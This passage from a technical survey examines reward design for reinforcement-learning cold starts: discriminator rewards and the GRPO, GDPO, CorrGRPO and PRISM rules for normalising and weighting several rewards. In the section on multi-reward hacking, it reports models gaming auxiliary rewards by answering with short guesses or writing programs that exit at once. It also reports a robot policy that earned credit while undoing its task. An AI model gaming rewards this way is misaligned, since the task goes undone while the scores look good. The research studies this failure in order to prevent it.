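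This guarantee is more useful for a cold start than that of potential-based shaping. Potential-based rewards cancel over an episode, so failed attempts at the same task receive equal totals. The discriminator's rewards do not have to cancel, so an attempt that follows the path of an earlier success for ten steps before failing can score higher than one that leaves it immediately, and even GRPO could learn from the difference.

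The guarantee can fail by chance. Suppose an episode consists of one action and its result, and the agent can choose a risky action that works 10% of the time or a safe one that works 50% of the time. Its records contain one success, from the risky action, and some failures from other actions. With λ = 0.05 and a clipping limit of 20, the values listed for the simulated experiments, the risky action gets a bonus of 1 and the untried safe action a penalty of 1. When the result is counted as well, the expected total is 0.3 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one. Repeated failures would eventually lower the risky action's bonus, but until then the reward favours the worse choice.

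The theorem also uses separate counts for each step, whereas the experiments used a single neural network for all steps. Separate counts stop an agent from earning rewards by standing still, since a state that was typical of success at step 10 may not be typical at step 11. Giving the network the step number did not improve results on average.

### Results on simulated and real robots

In most of the experiments, Tsao and colleagues used two reinforcement-learning methods to improve robot policies pretrained on demonstrations. DSRL learns which random noise to feed into the pretrained policy, and the other method adds a small correction to each of the policy's actions.

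| Tasks | With success visitation matching | With the outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks (LIBERO) | Over 80% success in every scene | Slower learning or lower final success |
| 3 simulated pick-and-place tasks (RoboCasa) | About 90% success | No improvement |
| 3 tasks on a real WidowX arm | Over 80% success | No improvement on two of the three |
| 4 simulated tasks with π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model | 90% success in about half the steps | 90% success |

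The real robot arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person marked each success. Each point on its learning curves comes from only 20 trials, and the simulated results average three runs. But the improvement appears with both training methods and with several kinds of pretrained policy, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The method also outperformed several other auxiliary rewards on the LIBERO tasks, including a novelty bonus, a reward model trained to rank episodes by outcome, and progress estimates from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another comparison used a version of GAIL with the same discriminator network and outcome reward. Its good collection contained only the successes from the first 20 episodes, and all later attempts, even successful ones, counted as poor. Its weaker results suggest that much of the method's benefit comes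 from updating the good collection and keeping successes out of the poor one.

Reinforcement learning was also the best way to use the discriminator, better than choosing the highest-scoring of 64 candidate actions or training the policy to maximise *D* directly. The exact reward formula mattered less. The log ratio was the most reliable, but every formula the experimenters tried beat the outcome reward alone.

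### Before the first success

Success visitation matching cannot end a cold start in which the agent never succeeds, because such an agent has no good collection. Under the theorem's counting rule, $w^+$ is then zero for every step, so every step receives −λβ and all attempts of equal length score the same. A neural network trained only on failures would learn to output values near 0 everywhere, and any remaining differences would be unrelated to the task.

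A discriminator can provide a useful reward after a single success. In the 21-cell corridor, a successful episode spends one step, or 5% of its time, in each of cells 0 to 19. A random agent spends about 31% of its steps in cell 0, 4.8% in cell 5 and 0.24% in cell 10. If the discriminator looks only at the cell, the log ratios of successful to random frequency in these three cells are −1.8, 0.05 and 3.0. A single success would therefore let the discriminator reward later attempts for moving right, even if they fail. But the agent would still have to find that success, which takes about a million random episodes on average.

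The wait for a first success was shorter in the main experiments. The π0 policy started with success rates of 10% to 30%, which gives an 88% to 99.9% chance of at least one success in the first 20 episodes. The LIBERO policies started with success rates of 1% to 55%. At 1%, the chance of a success in the first 20 episodes is only 18%, and the first success takes about 100 episodes on average.

The method worked on some of these harder tasks. In one LIBERO scene, four of the seven tasks started with success rates of 1% to 3%. The scene's average rose above 80%, so those four must have averaged at least 65%, even if the other three reached 100%. An agent can therefore learn from rare successes if it makes enough attempts to find them.

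In one experiment, Tsao and colleagues trained new policies on two simulated tasks, starting from a success rate of 0%. They put 200 successful demonstrations in the good collection at the start. The agent learned much better than with the outcome reward alone, but no better than with GAIL. They suggest that the two methods were almost equivalent because an untrained policy only produces failures, so both discriminators are trained on similar data. If so, the demonstrations overcame the cold start, and sorting the agent's own attempts added little.

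A pretrained model may reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use only three to five expert videos to adapt a video generator to a task. The generator then produces a new example of success for each starting position. The method has no discriminator and rewards the agent as its camera images become more similar to successive frames of the generated video, with an extra reward for close matches. Together with a sparse success reward, this worked about as well as hand-designed rewards on 18 tasks. The good examples still come from outside the agent, partly from the expert and partly from the generator's earlier training.

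### Rewarding policies that people can tell apart

A discriminator can also help with cold starts in preference learning, where people often cannot say which of two poor clips is better. *DAPPER* trains a discriminator to predict whether a person could rank the attempts of two policies. Its good examples are pairs that people ranked, and its poor examples are pairs they called a tie. While a new policy trains, it earns

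$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D$$

where $R^H$ is the learned preference reward and $R^D$ is the discriminator's average output when it compares the new policy with each earlier one. Here β is the weight of the second reward, which the experimenters set to 0.6. The new policy therefore learns to behave in ways that people prefer and that they can also compare with earlier behaviour.

Each round begins by training a new policy from scratch. The system then collects ten comparisons between the new policy and earlier ones, and updates both models. It is meant to favour earlier policies that are easy to compare with the new one, but the chosen setting makes the easiest at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the hardest. The selection was therefore practically random and cannot explain the results.

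In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with a particular body height and tilt. Five people first judged 105 pairs of walking videos. They could not decide on about 60% of the most similar pairs, but always chose one when the difference was large enough. The experimenters used these answers to set the thresholds at which a simulated annotator declared a tie.

*DAPPER* needed about a tenth as many comparisons as earlier methods. At the strictest threshold, methods that compared clips from a single policy did not learn the gait within 2,000 comparisons. Only the full method and a variant that rewarded new policies for differing as much as possible from earlier ones produced enough rankable pairs to learn it. Training new policies from scratch without either reward was not enough. Retraining slowed each round to 13 to 14 minutes, but the total time was still about half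 that of the fastest single-policy version.

The system also learned from labels by GPT-5, which compared still frames from the videos. With a single policy, 47% of the pairs were ties and 62% of the remaining labels were correct. With the full method, 24% were ties and 85% of the labels were correct. The robot reached the target posture only with the full method.

These robots did not face a full cold start, because hand-written constraints required each policy to walk forward at about 1 metre per second without turning or colliding with anything. The annotator therefore compared styles of walking and never had to choose between two robots that had both fallen. If every comparison ended in a tie, the discriminator would have no good examples, just as success visitation matching has none before the first success.

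### Discriminators that become too strong

Like a success classifier, a discriminator can become too accurate early in training and give nearly all of the policy's steps the same low score. It may also rely on differences unrelated to the task. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, suggests that its discriminator may have distinguished the expert's actions from the policy's by their size alone.

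A few errors by an overconfident discriminator can also disrupt training. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − *D*), is 2.3 at *D* = 0.9 but 13.8 at *D* = 0.999999. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that discriminators often become overconfident early on, and that a poor step scored near 1 can then cause a huge spike in reward.

The usual remedies limit either the reward or how well the discriminator can fit its data:

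- Clipping caps the reward, so that a single mistaken score cannot dominate an update.
- Label smoothing, which *STAR* applied to preference labels, keeps the log ratio between −2.2 and 2.2 if the labels are 0.9 and 0.1.
- Weight decay and gradient penalties favour discriminators whose output changes gradually from one state to the next.
- Replay trains the discriminator on older attempts as well as the latest ones, so that it does not fit one batch too closely.
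- Noise can make the poor collection more varied. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to the policy's actions, because its policy copies the expert so quickly that the discriminator would otherwise see few bad actions.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives some theoretical support for such measures, finding that penalising complexity in both the reward and the policy reduces the number of demonstrations and the amount of practice needed. But clipping and label smoothing only limit the size of the reward, so if the discriminator gives all of the policy's steps the same score, their rewards will still be the same.

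Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, show that a weaker discriminator is not always enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate, using 12,800 recorded steps from a stronger policy as examples of good behaviour. The reward was the log ratio in the later versions, and GRPO compared whole attempts by their total reward. The policy initially succeeded in 26.2% of attempts.

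| Training | Discriminator accuracy | Policy's learning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent discriminator updates, on states and actions | 99.8% | At most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
| Fewer updates and label smoothing | 70–80% | At most 0.00001 | About 26% |
| Joint positions only, with replay and weight decay | 78% | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | – | 0.00005 | 68.8% |
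| The same, then four passes over each batch | – | 0.00005 | 76.6% |

Making the discriminator less accurate did not help while the policy was learning too slowly to benefit. Each result comes from a single training run, and the first three versions differ in several ways, so the higher learning rate might also have helped the earlier discriminators. A gradient penalty made little difference to the success rate. The final policy came fairly close to the 81.6% achieved by a method that could use the stronger policy to score every action, but it used five times as many attempts.

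The table counts an attempt as a success if the object was on the plate at any point. Only 58.6% of the final policy's attempts ended with the object on the plate. In one recorded attempt by an earlier version, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. That version's discriminator received only joint positions, so the reward contained no direct information about where the object was.

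A discriminator can also be too weak. *KlaskTron-IL* stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's attempts rose above 75%. Training was stable and the discriminator's overall accuracy was 55% to 60%, but the agent played badly. The discriminator had still learned something useful, since its score fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball. The differences in score were probably too small to guide the policy. The paper suggests that examining a discriminator in this way can replace hand-tuning shaping rewards, even when the discriminator fails as a reward.

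If the discriminator trains too little, the policy may also learn to exploit its mistakes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this risk for language models that learn to reason from expert solutions. Its system updates the discriminator several times for each GRPO update of the policy, so the reward keeps up with the policy's changing answers. It also replays old answers and clips the reward for each token.

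## How several rewards are combined in one policy update

A designer who adds a classifier score, a discriminator's output or any other auxiliary reward to the main one has to decide how much each should count. The usual method is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K,$$

which the learning algorithm then treats as a single reward. The weights look like a statement of priorities, but a reward's influence on the update can differ greatly from its weight. In a cold start under GRPO, an auxiliary reward with a weight of 0.01 can have practically the same effect as one with a weight of 1.

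### Nominal weight and actual influence

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a reward affects the update only if it varies between rollouts. Write $\sigma_k$ for the standard deviation of reward *k* within the group and $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between rewards *j* and *k*. The variance of the total is then

$$\text{Var}(R)=\sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k\,\sigma_j\sigma_k\,\rho_{jk}.$$

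A reward's influence on the update depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers in a group earn a correctness reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and that this reward has a weight of 1. A fluency score out of 100 has a standard deviation of 20 and a weight of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated, correctness contributes 0.25 to the variance of the combined reward and fluency contributes 4. Fluency then accounts for 94% of the variance that the policy learns from, although its weight is one-tenth as large.

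*Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model without using any correct answers. It rewards each answer for agreeing with the model's other answers and for the model's confidence in it. Agreement ranges from 0 to 1, while confidence has a larger scale that depends on vocabulary size. When the experimenters added the two rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

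A reward's influence also depends on its correlation with the other rewards. Two rewards that always rise and fall together, each with a weight of 0.5, act like a single reward with a weight of 1. Spreads and correlations differ between questions and change during training, so a reward's influence varies even when its weight is fixed. For example, a format reward has no influence once every answer has the right format, and a correctness reward has no influence on a group in which every answer fails.

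### Different totals with the same advantages

Suppose a group has two rollouts and the designer adds two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one of the rewards, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. In another group, the second rollout earns both rewards. The totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, so they come out slightly smaller than in earlier examples.)

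Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *GDPO* to argue that GRPO discards useful information, since a rollout that earns both rewards should produce a stronger update than one that earns a single reward. The same information is lost in larger groups whenever the totals take just two values, because GRPO's advantages then depend only on how many rollouts have each value, not on how far apart the values are.

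### A small weight in a group of failures

Suppose four rollouts all fail, so the main reward is 0 for each, and their auxiliary rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.163, so the advantages are about −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. A weight of 0.01 makes both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the advantages stay the same.

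Training programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and only this constant limits the effect. The largest advantage stays at 1.22 with a constant of 0.000001 and falls to 1.15 with 0.0001. Even with the larger constant, a designer would have to reduce the weight to about 0.0001 to bring the largest advantage down to 0.17.

If one of the rollouts succeeds, the weight does control how much the auxiliary scores affect the advantages. Suppose the rollout with the lowest auxiliary score, 0.2, earns a main reward of 1. With an auxiliary weight of 0.01, that rollout's advantage is 1.50 and the other three have advantages of about −0.50, so the auxiliary scores make almost no difference. With a weight of 1, the auxiliary scores separate the failed rollouts: the one that scored 0.6 has an advantage of −0.13, and the two that scored 0.4 have −0.66.

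An auxiliary reward can thus provide a training signal in an all-fail group, as a cold start requires. But a small weight chosen as a safeguard no longer limits the auxiliary reward's influence in those groups, which may be nearly all the groups early in training. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect in a system that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Its auxiliary term is too small to reverse the order of two answers that the main reward ranks differently. When all the answers agree, though, the term alone produces advantages of ordinary size, even if the shared answer is wrong.

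*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves that the auxiliary reward's weight cancels in groups where every attempt fails, and shows how much harm this can do. Language models learned household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and its auxiliary reward was the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a weight. Over an episode, these changes sum to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so with a weight of 0.1 they could add at most 0.1 to the total reward. This reward has a form similar to potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but the guarantee does not apply here because the "potential" depends on the model's own predictions as well as the state.

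| Weight of the prediction reward | Typical size of the largest advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1% |

The advantages could grow this large because the program normalised rewards across all the steps in a group, up to 200 at a time. In the ALFWorld runs that collapsed, the policy settled into situations that it could predict but where it made no progress on the task, so prediction accuracy approached 100% while success fell to almost zero.

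Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to the level of training without the prediction reward. Skipping the all-fail groups helped less, leaving the rate 9.9 points below that level. In both ALFWorld and a second environment based on online shopping, no version of the prediction reward measurably beat training without it under the same normalisation. Giving an all-fail group a training signal therefore helps only if the auxiliary reward measures something that leads to success, as the partial credit for FlowFree puzzles did and predictability apparently did not.

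### Leaving out the standard deviation

If dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the problem, a designer could subtract the group mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does. The four failures would then have advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 with a weight of 1, and −0.002, 0, 0 and 0.002 with a weight of 0.01.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation suits noisy rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score from a reward model as a true value plus random error. When the true values in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the errors to the size of a real preference. Omitting this step improved both the quality and the variety of the model's answers, but it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

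Removing the division can also fail badly. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it never learned the format, and its accuracy was slightly lower. The division probably helped in groups where every answer was equally wrong but some had the right format, because it enlarged the small format reward there, just as it enlarged the auxiliary scores in the example above. The effect that ruined Wang's runs can therefore sometimes help a model learn from an auxiliary reward. In *CONCUR* (2026), GRPO without the division scored more than six points below the paper's reference run on mathematics.

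### GDPO and separate normalisation

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, changes the order of the operations. It normalises each reward within its group, takes the weighted sum, and then normalises that sum over all the rollouts in the batch:

$$A_i^{(k)}=\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\text{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r^{(k)})},\qquad S_i=\sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{S_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

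A reward that is constant within a group contributes zero to that group's advantages. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

In the example with two rollouts, GDPO distinguishes the two groups. The sums are −0.71 and 0.71 if the second rollout earns one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both. The batch step then divides all these sums by the same number.

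Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can learn from a group of three rollouts in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), so that every total is 1. This is wrong when the rewards have equal weights, because the normalised rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly. Two rewards that add up to a constant always have the same spread, so normalising them separately and weighting them equally gives no learning signal.

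In the all-fail group, GDPO multiplies the normalised auxiliary scores by their weight, so the largest sum is 1.22 with a weight of 1 and 0.012 with a weight of 0.01. The resulting advantage depends on the rest of the batch. The table shows the largest advantage in an all-fail group, assuming a large batch in which every group has the same four auxiliary scores, some groups contain one success, and success is unrelated to the auxiliary score.

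| Groups with a success | GRPO, either weight | GDPO, weight 1 | GDPO, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.15 | 0.02 |

If nothing in the batch succeeds, the batch's standard deviation is proportional to the auxiliary weight, so the weight cancels, as it does in GRPO. In the very first stage of a cold start, a small weight therefore does not reduce the auxiliary reward's influence under GDPO. Once even 1% of groups contain a success, the small weight cuts the auxiliary reward's advantages to a tenth.

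### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In mathematics and programming, the model also earned a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens, but in programming it earned this reward only if its code passed every test.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
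| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |

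GDPO did better in every row, and the tool-calling results are averages of five runs. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, both methods made the models' answers shorter but less accurate, and GDPO reduced accuracy less. GRPO was slightly ahead on some easier tests. Most of these models could already do the task. The closest case to a cold start was the smaller tool-calling model, which initially used the right format less than 5% of the time.

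Later comparisons by other groups are mixed. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, with separate rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. Before training, the model scored 43.3 on a test of correctness and completeness. After training, it scored 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately, and 38.0 when they summed the rewards first, as GRPO does.

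*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) found that GDPO helped much less in programming with seven rewards. Averaged over four tests, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three model sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the fourth. In the tool-calling experiments in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026), with three rewards, GDPO's accuracy on new problems was 0.446 and GRPO's was 0.397, but the two were about equal with two rewards and with four. GDPO's benefit seems to depend heavily on the choice of rewards, and it is probably largest when their scales differ a lot.

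### Small differences and easy rewards

A drawback of separate normalisation is that it enlarges trivial differences in each reward, just as GRPO does with a single reward. Olaleye and colleagues used a length reward that could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that received some credit for accuracy. They suspect that these unimportant differences drove part of GDPO's updates.

Giving the auxiliary reward a lower weight does not fully solve this problem. *CONCUR* points out that when every answer in a group has the highest main reward, the auxiliary reward alone determines their order, however small its weight. The problem therefore returns in such groups late in training.

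Rewards on the same scale are not necessarily equally easy to earn. In the mathematics experiments, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly began to write longer answers again only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

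Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why a policy tends to favour an easy reward over a harder one. They consider a policy that can either take a shortcut, which always earns the auxiliary reward and never the main one, or make a serious attempt, which earns the main reward with probability *ρ* and never the auxiliary one. If both rewards are worth 1, the shortcut earns 1 and a serious attempt earns *ρ* on average, so the shortcut is better unless serious attempts always succeed. They prove that a policy trained with an idealised version of GRPO, which follows the average update exactly, ends up always taking the shortcut, even if it starts out mostly making serious attempts.

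With unequal weights, the shortcut has a higher average total reward whenever its weight exceeds *ρ* times the weight of the main reward. For a policy that succeeds once in a thousand serious attempts, even an auxiliary weight of 0.002 is too high. In a cold start *ρ* is small by definition, so the auxiliary reward has to increase with progress on the task, or the policy will learn to collect that reward instead of doing the task.

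Trained models did take such shortcuts. When rewarded for brevity, they shortened their solutions to a guess of a few tokens, and when rewarded for fast programs, they wrote programs that exited immediately and solved nothing. Li and colleagues found that lowering the auxiliary weight delayed this collapse but did not prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent the collapse either. The alternatives are to change the weights during training or to give the main reward priority.

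### Rewards that overlap

Suppose a designer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6. After separate normalisation, each reward's covariance with the weighted sum is its own weight plus the other's weight times the correlation. This is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 for accuracy and 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.1 for format. Format has half the weight but follows the combined signal almost as closely as accuracy does, because both rewards add their shared variation to the sum.

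Rewards for language models often overlap like this. A program cannot pass its tests unless it runs, and cannot run unless it compiles. In the tool-calling experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, every other reward was zero whenever accuracy was zero. From the correlations measured across the batch, they calculated that the overlap would account for 34% of the variance of a sum of two normalised rewards, and 57% for a sum of four.

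CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps GRPO's total reward but changes what it divides by:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k\rho_{jk}}}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of rewards, including each reward paired with itself, and leaves out any reward that is constant within the group. The denominator is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 2 for two rewards that always agree, where the 2 exactly offsets the double counting. The rules give the following largest advantages in the two earlier examples, with GDPO's figures taken before the batch step.

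| Rule | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 | Four failures, weight 1 | Four failures, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Without the standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| GDPO | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.012 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

CorrGRPO restores the effect of a small weight in an all-fail group, even if the whole batch fails, because it no longer divides by the spread of the reward. But it gives a rollout that earns one reward the same advantage as a rollout that earns both, which GDPO was designed to correct. This is a fault only if the second reward adds information.

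Hu and colleagues tested the rule on programming, tool calling and agents' resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their data. With it, their largest programming model solved 55 of 228 new LeetCode problems, compared with 36 with GRPO and 37 with GDPO. Across four model sizes, the average score on four programming tests was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. In one security test, a combined score for usefulness and resistance to attack rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

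The paper's appendix shows that the rule changes the size of each group's update but not its direction, so if fluency accounts for 94% of the variation in the total reward, it still does under CorrGRPO. Some of the improvement may come from smaller updates. In the programming experiments, each weighted reward could vary by at most 0.6, so if the rewards are positively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are about a third the size of GRPO's or less. The trained policies also tended to keep more variety in their answers, which would fit with smaller updates. Applying the correlation rule to GDPO's batch step did not help, and the programming average fell from 48.9 to 48.2.

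Whitened Advantage Summation, a November 2026 method from Olaleye and colleagues, also changes the direction of the update. It normalises each reward over the whole batch and then *whitens* the results, transforming them into uncorrelated components that are each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. The designer's weights apply to these components. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the effective weights on the normalised rewards become 0.99 and 0.20.

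The method's weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and it was higher in every paired run (seven with three rewards, three with four). On new problems, however, its accuracy was about the same as GDPO's with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. With two rewards, its training reward was lower than GDPO's. The method also replaces normalisation within groups with normalisation over the batch, so the experiments with three and four rewards cannot show which change produced their results.

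Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. If two rewards have weights *a* and *b*, the one with the smaller weight gets a negative effective weight when their correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the correlation between correctness and format was about 0.98 early in training, so the effective weights were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

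Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between rewards needs no correction if the designer wants to maximise their weighted total as it stands. During a cold start, correlation also can't show whether the main reward overlaps with the others, because a reward that is always zero has no correlation with anything. In that case, CorrGRPO leaves the main reward out, and Whitened Advantage Summation treats all the rewards in the batch as uncorrelated.

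### Separate policies for separate rewards

All these rules produce one number per rollout, so rewards that favour opposite behaviours partly cancel. For example, a correctness reward may favour longer reasoning while a length reward favours shorter reasoning, and their combined gradient may then do little to increase either reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) describes PRISM, a system that avoids adding the rewards. It trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them.

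To write an answer, the system combines the scores, or *logits*, that each policy gives to every possible next token:

$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^+-\gamma z^-,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

With three rewards, for example, the positive policies might have weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and the negative policy a weight of 0.05. The combined policy produces the rollouts, and each positive policy then learns from its own reward with a modified GRPO advantage. All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so the shared model does not learn from bad answers.

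PRISM had the highest overall score in a test on science questions with three models. The table gives this score, which averages three measures over two sets of questions: accuracy, correct format, and the share of answers that are both accurate and correctly formatted.

| Model | GRPO on the summed reward | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
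| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The paper reports 71.3 for the second model, but the individual scores it lists average 65.9. Most of the first model's large gain came from format. On the harder set of questions, 81% of its answers had the right format, compared with 26% with GDPO, while accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. In tool calling, PRISM and GDPO scored nearly the same. The paper also describes GDPO's last step as normalising within the group instead of over the batch. If its experiments did the same, giving a reward a small weight would have had no effect in the GDPO baseline for any group where every answer failed.

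A user can change the weights α after training. In a tool-calling test, accuracy was highest when the correctness policy had the largest weight, and format was best when the format policy did. But memory and computation grow with the number of rewards, since a system with three rewards runs four policies for every token. Some of the conflict also remains, because every positive policy still updates the same shared model.

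Separate policies have another drawback in a cold start. When every rollout fails, they all get the same main reward, so the policy for that reward has nothing to learn from. The auxiliary policies still train at full strength, because a small α reduces their effect on the answers but not how much they change the shared model.

### Robots and value functions

Scale also matters when robots learn with a value network. Santana notes that the size of the advantages drifts as the policy, the rewards and the value estimates change, and that large advantages make updates too aggressive while small ones slow learning. Standard versions of PPO therefore normalise the advantages over the whole batch instead of within a group.

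This makes them more like GDPO's batch step than like GRPO. A small weight on the auxiliary reward still limits its influence as long as some episodes in the batch earn the main reward. If none do, the remaining variation comes from the auxiliary reward and from errors in the value network, and normalisation scales that variation up to full size.

*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) resembles GDPO more directly. It trains a legged robot with an arm, using separate value networks, or *critics*, for the rewards for walking, arm movement and footstep timing. It normalises the advantages from each critic and then adds them together. The footstep rewards have their own critic because they are relatively sparse and the other rewards could otherwise outweigh them.

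*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also computes a separate advantage for each reward, but divides them all by the standard deviation of their sum, because normalising them separately would erase their relative sizes. If two uncorrelated advantages have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, this rescales them to about 1 and 0.01, while separate normalisation would make both 1. Keeping the ratio is right if the designer chose it deliberately. For a sparse reward that the robot has only just begun to earn, separate normalisation speeds up learning but also adds noise.

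Scale matters most in methods that put the advantage in an exponent. A common rule is to weight each stored action in training by $e^{\beta A}$, where *A* is its advantage and β is a constant. With β = 1, if the advantages in a batch differ by at most 0.1, the best action counts at most 1.1 times as much as the worst, and the policy hardly changes. If they differ by 10, the best counts about 22,000 times as much, and the policy may learn almost entirely from one example. *AWLS* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, rescales the advantages in each batch to between 0 and 1, so the best action counts at most $e^{\beta}$ times as much as the worst. But rescaling also enlarges small differences in a batch of only failures, so the policy may learn to copy a failure whose value the value network overestimates.

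## Changing the weights during training and putting the main goal first

An auxiliary reward is most useful before the policy's first successes, when nothing else distinguishes one failure from another. Once the policy succeeds regularly, the same reward can pull it away from the goal. Designers have three main ways to prevent this: they can gradually reduce the auxiliary reward's weight during training, constrain the policy to do well on the main reward, or combine the advantages computed from the two rewards so that the main one takes priority.

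### The weight at which the preferred policy flips

Suppose the mug robot earns 1 for putting the mug on the coaster, plus an auxiliary reward for keeping its gripper near the mug. Policy A pushes the mug and moves away. It succeeds in 80% of attempts and earns an average auxiliary reward of 0.2. Policy B stays near the mug, succeeds in 50% of attempts and earns an average auxiliary reward of 0.8. With an auxiliary weight of *w*, policy A earns 0.8 + 0.2*w* on average and policy B earns 0.5 + 0.8*w*. These totals are equal at *w* = 0.5, and at any higher weight training favours policy B, even though it succeeds less often.

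In general, if *S* is a policy's success rate and *H* its average auxiliary reward, the preference flips at

$$w^* = \frac{S_A - S_B}{H_B - H_A}.$$

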